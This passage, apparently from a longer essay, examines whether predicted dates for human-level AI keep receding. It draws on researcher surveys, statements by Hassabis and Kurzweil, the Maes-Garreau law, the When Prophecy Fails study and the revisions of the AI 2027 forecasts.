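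Kurzweil's other predictions provide some independent evidence. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check his 1999 predictions for the following decade and found his record "surprisingly good". But Kurzweil rated his own record much too generously, which they think casts some doubt on his later predictions. Most of the predictions they checked concerned computers and their uses, where hardware trends are a real help. They are weaker evidence about whether faster hardware leads to a mind.

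### What the surveys of researchers show

Surveys are better evidence than famous people's predictions because they include lesser-known researchers. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has several times put nearly the same questions to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered. The 2022 survey had 738 participants and the 2023 survey 2,778.

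The survey's main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it. This standard is demanding, since a machine that matched people at office work but could not rewire a house would fail it.

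A second question was about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which this has a 50 per cent chance of happening, according to the combined forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The horizons are in brackets.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
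|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) |
| 2022 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) |
| 2023 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) |

The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving one year earlier, a slippage of about −0.2. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year, a slippage of about −10. From 2016 to 2023 overall, slippage was (2047 − 2061) ÷ 7 = −2.

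The predicted date for full automation did recede by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, or about 4.7 years per year, but then moved 48 years closer. Two questions about nearly the same event therefore gave opposite results in those six years, and anyone could defend either view of AI forecasts by citing only one of the questions.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions produce dates about 70 years apart. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. One possible reason is that respondents answered questions about specific occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about full automation, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

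Forecasts also depend on how the same question is worded. Half the participants named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving, and the others gave the chance that it would arrive by a given year. In 2023 those who named years put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the thirteen-year change between surveys, but the wording does not explain the change, because both surveys combined the two versions in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was closer than the combined forecast had been in 2022.

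The dates also depend on how the researchers combined the answers. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The 2022 survey's date was originally 2059 and became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning, according to a footnote in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). A difference of a year or two between surveys therefore means nothing, but thirteen years is too large to dismiss in this way.

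A more serious weakness is that each survey reached different people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) partly avoided this by resurveying some of the 2016 researchers in 2019. Their 50 per cent date moved from 2062 to 2076. That is a slippage of 4.7 years per year elapsed, as bad as the one for full automation between 2016 and 2022, but the group was so small that the change was not statistically significant. The full 2019 sample gave 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts had found in 2016.

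Forecasts for smaller achievements are also mixed. Grace and colleagues could compare later answers with those from 2016 for 18 tasks, and the predicted dates had moved later for 15 of them and earlier for three. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier. The average shift across all 32 was one year earlier, compared with thirteen years for high-level machine intelligence. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the contrast also suggests that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of particular tasks.

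An earlier survey suggests that predicted dates were fairly stable over the longer term. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. The AI Impacts figure of 2047, from ten years later, falls within that range. Müller and Bostrom asked different people and used a definition that was easier to meet, so calculating an exact shift would be misleading, but the results do not show a date that stays twenty years away as time passes.

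AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon. The latest published figures in this series therefore predate most of the recent progress.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The best-known forecasts moved closer during 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and is now its chairman, had long said that AGI was at least five to ten years away. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in that interview, which Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* also reports.

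The middle of his range moved from about mid-2030 to early 2029 in four months, a slippage of between −3 and −4. Two rounded numbers are too little evidence to extrapolate from that rate, which would have AGI arrive within seven months. Slippage is much more reliable when measured over years than over months.

Hassabis has changed his predicted date for AGI but kept a demanding definition of it. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought. He has proposed training an AI only on what scientists knew shortly before one of Einstein's discoveries, to see whether it could make the discovery itself.

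Legg's date of 2028 is for what he calls "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, but not everything the most gifted people have done. If he had a harder standard in mind in 2011, his date has held steady partly because he now uses an easier one.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, and the researchers behind the AI 2027 scenario have also moved their forecasts earlier.

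AI's current abilities give these people reasons to revise their dates. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

Researchers had not expected this so early. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of this kind by 2050, 27 years away, but it took only three years. The researchers had expected even the routine proof of publishable theorems to take 22 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in another survey, from 2025, one quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by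 2040 at 81 per cent and another quarter at only 30 per cent. In mathematics, then, the researchers of the 2020s underestimated the speed of progress, the opposite of Simon's mistake.

One early success does not show that the dates for human-level AI are right. People once thought that only a general intelligence could beat the world chess champion, but Deep Blue did it without being one. Mathematics also suits computers unusually well, because a program can check a proof line by line and so tell good attempts from bad ones. The comparison with chess is weaker than it used to be, though, because the same model can now write software, discuss poetry and work on a proof. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam told Popular Science that researchers were "just building better and better specialized systems" and were not moving towards general AI at all. That was a reasonable description of the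 systems of 2014, but his forecast has held up less well than Kurzweil's.

Near-term forecasts have also done fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for that year was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Half of those forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success in predicting test scores a year ahead gives them some credibility, but it doesn't show that they can predict accurately five years ahead.

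Many experts expect a longer wait than the heads of the companies do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts considered an AI system that could beat 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every job that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected it by 2050. That is about twenty years later than Hassabis's date, even though the standard excludes mainly physical jobs.

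### Is AGI a real threshold?

Some people think AGI has already arrived. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) collected statements from the autumn of 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September that humanity had entered the age of AGI. Three days later, a podcast host asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, how many years away AGI was. Huang said he thought it was already here, but quickly added that AI agents still had no chance of building a company like Nvidia on their own.

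Brockman and Hassabis cannot both be right if they mean the same thing by AGI. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the concept itself is the problem. *AGI's ETA*, a notice from NYU Tandon, reports that he calls AGI "a convenient fiction". If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether the date has receded, because the predictions never had a fixed target.

The surveys give Togelius some support. Specialists gave dates 70 years apart for two versions of almost the same question, so they probably have no single event in mind. A vague term also helps people avoid admitting failure, because a company can lower the standard to announce that AGI is here and a sceptic can raise it each time a machine passes a test.

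But a term that is vague in conversation can be defined precisely for a survey or a bet. AI Impacts kept the same definition of high-level machine intelligence from 2016 to 2023, so a changed definition does not explain the change in its survey dates. Kurzweil and Kapor also agreed on rules for their bet.

Togelius's point is more persuasive as a claim about how AI develops. AI had beaten the world's best Go players by 2017, yet researchers in the 2023 survey thought it was still 17 years from being able to wire a new house. If machines overtake people in one skill after another, over decades, AGI will not arrive in any single year. That would be a problem for forecasters trying to name a date, and it would make AI less like the millennium, which in Cohn's definition comes suddenly and changes everything at once.

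### The singularity on an exponential curve

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has a different explanation for why the singularity always seems near. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) describes a conversation in which Kelly argued that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. Language was a singularity, Kelly said, and no one living through its beginnings could have known what it would do to human society. The AI singularity will likewise always be "about to happen" because, in Gilman's paraphrase, every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off.

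The mathematics supports Kelly. If the power of computers doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in any ten-year period, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Someone in 2000 looks ahead to a thousandfold increase by 2010, and someone in 2010 looks ahead to another by 2020. An exponential curve has no bend at which it suddenly becomes steep. It only seems to have one because the part behind the observer looks flat next to the part ahead, and the apparent bend moves along with the observer.

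If "singularity" means a change that is enormous by present standards, its date therefore moves one year later every year, a slippage of exactly 1, even though progress is real and never slows down. Kelly's argument shows how the old joke can be true without anyone being dishonest or foolish.

His argument does not apply to a fixed standard. If human-level AI requires computers a thousand times as powerful as those of 2000, and power doubles every year, it will arrive in 2010 whether someone makes the calculation in 2000 or in 2009. Slippage is 0, and the horizon shrinks by a year each year, as Kurzweil's has. Kurzweil also set a fixed standard for the singularity. He chose 2045 as the year in which people would create a billion times as much machine intelligence as all the human intelligence that existed when he was writing. That amount may be impossible to measure, but it does not depend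 on when someone makes the forecast.

Kelly's argument also depends on the curve being exponential. In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one, so the doublings could become faster. If the first doubling took eight years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total time would never exceed sixteen years. A curve like this does have a special date, which is the same for every observer. Any real process that doubled this way would eventually reach some limit, but the change before then could still be very sudden.

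Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress in AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. One increase in speed is not enough to show that the doublings will keep getting shorter.

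### Abundance and longer lives

The promises that most resemble salvation are those of plenty for everyone and an escape from death. The predicted dates for these have not moved closer in the same way as those for human-level AI.

The abundance Musk predicts depends on robots that do physical work. The closest match in the surveys is the full automation of labour, which Musk expects by 2036 and to which the researchers in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The researchers also gave dates for four particular jobs. Compared with 2016, their dates had moved later for truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, whose work involves handling things or dealing with customers, and earlier only for their own job, AI research.

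Good's argument gives a reason to think that human-level AI might shorten the wait for everything else. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median answer gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived, and an 80 per cent chance that it would be after thirty years. Hassabis is more optimistic and expects AGI to have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which would fit a century of change into a decade.

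He thinks people will notice the benefits first in medicine. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also leads, was founded in 2021 and raised 2.1 billion dollars in May 2026. In October it was still planning its first human trial, for the end of the year, according to 澎湃新闻. AI may have made it much quicker to find a promising molecule, but researchers still have to wait to see what happens to the patients in a trial. Treatments for ageing would take even longer to test, because their purpose is to change what happens over decades.

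Predictions of immortality often can't be checked for slipping dates. Nobody could show before around the year 3000 that Kurzweil and de Grey were wrong about the first person to live to 1,000.

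## Are the predicted dates shaped by wishful thinking?

Kurzweil has kept the same date for human-level AI since 1999, but he may have picked it because he wanted to live to see it. People who hope that a technology will save them have a reason to expect it soon enough to benefit, and to go on believing when it doesn't come. If wishes shape the predicted dates, forecasters' ages should help predict the dates they choose, and forecasters whose predictions fail should tend to make excuses or redefine the event rather than admit a mistake.

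### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading their minds. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who worked with her, described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*. He wrote that Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, plotted each predicted date beside the year that person would turn seventy, and found that the two matched in every case.

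Kevin Kelly retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium, and based a law on it. He named the law after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same habit in predictions about other technologies. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date.

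Maes never wrote up her talk and did not keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she counted or whether she left any out. Kelly and a researcher therefore collected all the predictions of the singularity they could find, along with the forecasters' birthdates. Only half of the predictions put the singularity before the forecaster's death, which is short of "most", even though Kelly assumed that everyone would live to 100.

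Brooks describes predicted dates that cluster just before the forecaster's death, whereas Kelly says only that they fall somewhere within the forecaster's life. Kelly's pattern is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a forty-year-old who thinks a technology is twenty years away will normally expect to live to see it.

A few famous predictions can suggest the pattern Brooks describes, but others don't fit it. Herbert Simon, born in 1916, expected machines to do all human work by 1985, when he would be 69, only a year off Maes's rule. But Marvin Minsky would have been in his late forties at the date *Life* attributed to him, and Alan Turing would have been 88 at the date he predicted.

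Kelly suggested that people place whatever they can imagine within their own lifetimes because they find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone. He noted that forecasters had also picked 2040, when most baby boomers should be dead, as the year China's economy would overtake America's and the world's population would peak. Neither event would save anyone from dying, so if dates for such events cluster in the same way as dates for the singularity, the hope of immortality is probably not the cause.

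### Armstrong and Sotala's count

Five years later, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used much better data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and if they gave a range, he used the midpoint.

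For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each forecaster's expected death, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance. The three extra cases are weak evidence that forecasters tend to choose dates near their own deaths.

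Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Twenty-one of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They describe a possible motive, which would be self-interest rather than hope for rescue. A forecaster who names a date that far off can take credit for working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong during their career.

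Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and their horizons were spread much like those in the other groups. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a warning that newer forecasts might contain the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the other groups included these 15 failures, and because a forecast needed a fairly short horizon to have failed by 2012.

The predicted dates might cluster even without wishful thinking. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting human-level AI is forecasting a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades to learn the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a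 problem that needs a new idea, since no one could sensibly estimate when it would be proved. With so little evidence, forecasters may settle on twenty years because it sounds neither reckless nor timid.

### The mistake in the expert comparison

The most quoted result of the 2012 paper was that experts predicted much the same dates as everyone else. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result rested on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded how each person reached the prediction, and nothing in the data recorded who was an expert. "Expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster had relied on an expert's intuition (often the forecaster's own) without giving further reasons.

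An AI researcher who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a "non-expert". Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks, I. J. Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, which makes the groups' agreement less surprising.

Armstrong then counted again, this time by the forecasters' occupations.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
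| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Every group except "everyone else" still preferred dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The claim that expertise makes no difference no longer held, because people who worked on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date in that range.

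Wishful thinking could explain that gap, since AGI researchers presumably wanted their work to succeed. Selection explains it equally well, because someone who thinks general intelligence is a century away will probably choose a different career. The people left in the field will be optimists even if hope hasn't affected their judgement.

### Age and the predicted wait

Grace's correction did not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law because that test did not use the expert column. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the law again by comparing forecasters' ages with the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If everyone had the same lifespan and predicted AI for the year of their death, each extra year of age would shorten the wait by a year, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in predicted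 waits.

This is good evidence that forecasters do not generally place human-level AI just before their own deaths. It does not contradict Kelly's broader wording, because a thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old who both say "twenty years" can both expect to live to see it. It also does not rule out the influence of wishes unrelated to age, such as the wish for funding or for one's own work to matter.

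Uploading would save the forecaster's life, whereas human-level AI might not, and AI Impacts suggests that the Maes-Garreau law might hold for predictions of uploading but not for predictions of AI. Maes counted predictions of uploading, so her result and the later data can both be right. In practice, though, the two events are hard to separate. The colleagues Kelly describes expected the first superhuman AI to work out uploading almost immediately, so they expected to be saved as soon as AI arrived. Other forecasters regard AI as a useful product or a mortal danger, and pooling their dates with those of people who expect AI to save them could hide the effect of wishful thinking.

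AI Impacts proposes a more direct test. If hope drives the predicted dates, people who expect AI to be good for society should also expect it sooner. Some of the best-known forecasts that AI will arrive soon now come from people who dread it, which counts against that theory.

### When Prophecy Fails

Wishful thinking may show more clearly after a prediction fails. The classic study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

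No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had mostly turned reporters away now contacted the newspapers themselves. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Followers who had sacrificed a great deal for the prophecy could not bear to give it up. As long as they had other believers around them, they could relieve the discomfort by winning converts, whose agreement would make the belief seem true.

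Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar (not the Kelly of the Maes-Garreau law), argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that this story is largely false. He used newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers, which show that the group was trying to win converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had sent announcements to editors, and a magazine printed two of them. Martin had upset local parents by preaching to their children.

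The psychologists also judged similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman who had called, and the book presents this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin lectured a visiting air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book uses this visit to illustrate the new zeal.

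The notes are most damaging about the night the saucers failed to arrive, when the psychologists themselves prompted two of their best examples of dissonance. Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied with a long speech in which he said, "I can't afford to doubt." Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken had gone back in and declared that his doubts were gone.

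The group dissolved within months. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy.

Kelly's evidence is very strong on recruiting but weaker on whether the believers rationalised. Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly counts this as backing down, but it is also a classic example of redefining an event so that believers can say it happened. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the date but went on believing in extraterrestrials and psychic messages, which had made the date plausible.

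*When Prophecy Fails* also drew on the Millerites, a much larger movement. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by the spring of 1844. When spring passed, his followers settled on 22 October. Nothing happened then either, and most of them gradually left the movement. A minority decided that the date was correct but marked the start of a new stage of Christ's work in heaven rather than his return. Some of them helped found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

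Most Millerites left after their prophecy failed in 1844, so looking only at the Adventists who emerged from the movement gives the misleading impression that failed prophecies strengthen belief. Kelly makes this objection to the research as a whole, since groups that survived are easier to study. Of the five groups that an influential 1985 review counted as survivors, two had collapsed immediately. Later studies of a Baha'i sect and of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced enthusiasm or recruiting.

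Yudkowsky suggested in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" that doubters are the first to leave after a failure, so the average remaining member is more committed even though nobody has changed their mind. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, notes that the essay relied on the discredited book *When Prophecy Fails*. However, the mechanism doesn't depend on Martin's group, and it fits the Millerites well. It could also operate among AI forecasters if those whose predictions fail stop making them.

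### Updating and rationalising

Some postponements are perfectly reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4 per cent. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.5

so the date with even odds is twenty years away. If a year passes without AI, the forecaster does the same sum, gets the same answer and moves the date a year later. Slippage is exactly 1, as in the old joke, but the forecaster has made no error and indulged no wish.

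A date that moves is therefore not enough to show rationalising, and it helps to look at what the forecaster said beforehand. A prediction with no stated test can't be shown to be wrong. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction more precise. The post says the prediction will probably be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027" and describes the less capable systems that are likely instead, such as AI that usually completes a research engineer's full-day task. It also points out that Anthropic's statements are unclear about how likely the company thinks its prediction is. Without that probability, a miss could mean either a bad forecast or bad luck.

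Martin and the Millerites both settled on an exact day, which gave their predictions a clear test but did not make them good forecasters. They did not routinely score their own predictions. A forecaster who publishes both hits and misses, under rules fixed in advance, gives other people a way to judge the next prediction.

The direction of revisions is informative too. If a forecaster knows that next year's evidence will lower her estimate, she should lower it today. Suppose she gives AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. Good news might raise that to 70 per cent and bad news might cut it to 30, but if she is reasoning well, her possible future estimates still average 50. Over many revisions, then, her estimate should both rise and fall. This strictly applies only to the chance of AI by a fixed year. The even-odds date can move later simply because time passes without AI arriving,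 as in the example above, so a few postponements in a row are weak evidence of wishful thinking.

### Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

Kurzweil publishes scores for his predictions and has put his accuracy at 86 per cent. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. An article supported this claim by citing a Wikipedia list of his predictions. A sceptical software engineer checked that list and found that only 7 per cent of the predictions were accurate.

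The gap seems too large to be honest disagreement over vague predictions. The volunteers who checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for Armstrong and colleagues rated them far more favourably than the engineer did, but they also thought he had marked himself generously. His own score is therefore a poor guide to his accuracy, and it suggests a bias, since he rounds in his own favour.

The bias appears most clearly in his predictions about death. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year per year. The real gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a delay of 18 years in 15 years, or 1.2 years per year, while his date for human-level AI had not changed.

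That is what wishful thinking would look like in a man born in 1948. He was 63 at the first date and will be 81 at the second, so both fall within a plausible lifetime. But he made his predictions about computers and bodies in the same way, by extending a trend and expecting it to speed up. Computers improved enormously and lifespans did not, so his method alone could have produced both results.

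Around 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur but had a "target date" of 2005, which he thought he could reach if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The target was openly a wish, and because nobody provided the money, missing it did not prove him wrong. Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and would have been about 26 in 2005, so his target does not support the theory that forecasters choose dates just before they die.

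He later told readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This is a sweeping admission of error that does not identify which judgements were wrong or why. Like Martin, he dropped the date but kept much of the underlying belief, in his case that machine intelligence will transform the world. Unlike her, he also gave up the hope of salvation, concluding that machine intelligence will probably kill everyone. Someone protecting that hope would be unlikely to reach this conclusion.

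### The revisions of AI 2027

The most detailed public record of how predicted dates have changed comes from forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario of AI progress through 2027 with two endings. In one, people slow the technology down, and in the other, they race ahead and AI kills everyone.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have, at various times, given AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row adds the change they announced in April 2026.

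| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's date | Lifland's date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo and July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a later guess at what he would have said, based on the 30 per cent chance he gave by 2040. Still, the record shows large moves in both directions. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved about three and a half years later, far more than in the joke. Someone who looked only at that year would have thought he was postponing the date the way a prophet postpones the end of the world.

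The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had moved the date for AI that can code by itself from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected that such reports compared two different statistics. When the scenario was published, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their even-odds dates, by which they thought such AI was as likely as not to have arrived, were already later. The even-odds date is later than the most likely year when the remaining possibilities stretch over decades, just as a country's middle income is usually higher than its most common one.

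The objection is correct, but the authors share the blame. They put 2027 in the title and, by their own account, did not report the later dates very prominently. In November 2025, after doubts about the date had grown, they added a note to the scenario explaining the difference. Kokotajlo had said publicly in April 2025 that his even-odds date was 2028, so they did not invent the explanation afterward.

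Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75. At 75 per cent, events that the scenario places a year ahead take 16 months. Another way of averaging the same results would have given them 75 per cent from the start, but they chose the less flattering method because they thought it was more accurate, whereas Kurzweil rounds in his own favour.

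The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its predicted dates earlier. The main evidence was METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, judged by the time a person would need. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how quickly this length doubles from every five and a half months to every four. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to handle before it could replace a company's programmers, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. The faster doubling came from data, but the lower threshold depended much more on his impression of one model, so a wish or a fear could have influenced it.

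*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project admits that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose those inputs, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simpler model before choosing some of his. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence for the dates than it seems.

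The August update also lists failures. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen, and it greatly overestimated how much the public would be thinking about AI. But the authors dropped some older predictions from the scoring, and they announced that their forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption makes sense for studying what the technology can do, but it also means the authors could blame a missed date on regulation or caution.

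The largest recent change in the predicted dates came on 10 November 2026. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research implied an acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had previously seen a 50% chance that, before 2029, an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Lifland and colleagues explain that all the authors now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work.

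Outsiders have reached similar conclusions about the record. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had expected slower progress from the start, says the scenario's authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and then quickly moved back. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check by MIT Technology Review, which found the scenario largely right about AI companies' revenue, spending on data centres, and AI's ability to write code and hack, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory change. An independent tracker that splits the scenario into 66 testable claims put real progress at about 70 per cent of the predicted pace until a few weeks before that check, close to the authors' own figure.

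The authors have predicted the growth of a technology quite well, but they have been much less successful in predicting that society would change along with it. A forecaster carried away by the millenarian idea of a remade world could make that error, but so could anyone who knows more about computers than about governments.

### Heaven's charge

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven (2025) argues that believers in AGI can fit their belief to any outcome. If AI improves quickly, they can say AGI is close. If it improves slowly, they can say AGI will take a little longer. If a company announces that AGI has arrived and nothing much changes, they can say the real thing is still to come.

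Parts of the AI 2027 record support him. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the beliefs its authors had not changed. The first was that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built, which no delay could refute. The authors have also switched between milestones, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder to a superhuman researcher. They define each one carefully, but a casual reader could easily lose track of which prediction is due.

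A belief that no delay can refute may still be reasonable if other evidence could weaken it. Geologists are confident that an active volcano will erupt again, though they cannot name the year, and some readings would make them less worried. The AI 2027 forecasters have given examples of evidence that would weaken their own forecast. In April 2026 they wrote that if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it would not happen by then. In 2025 they also moved their dates later because progress was slower than they had expected, which they would not have needed to do if they were only protecting their belief.

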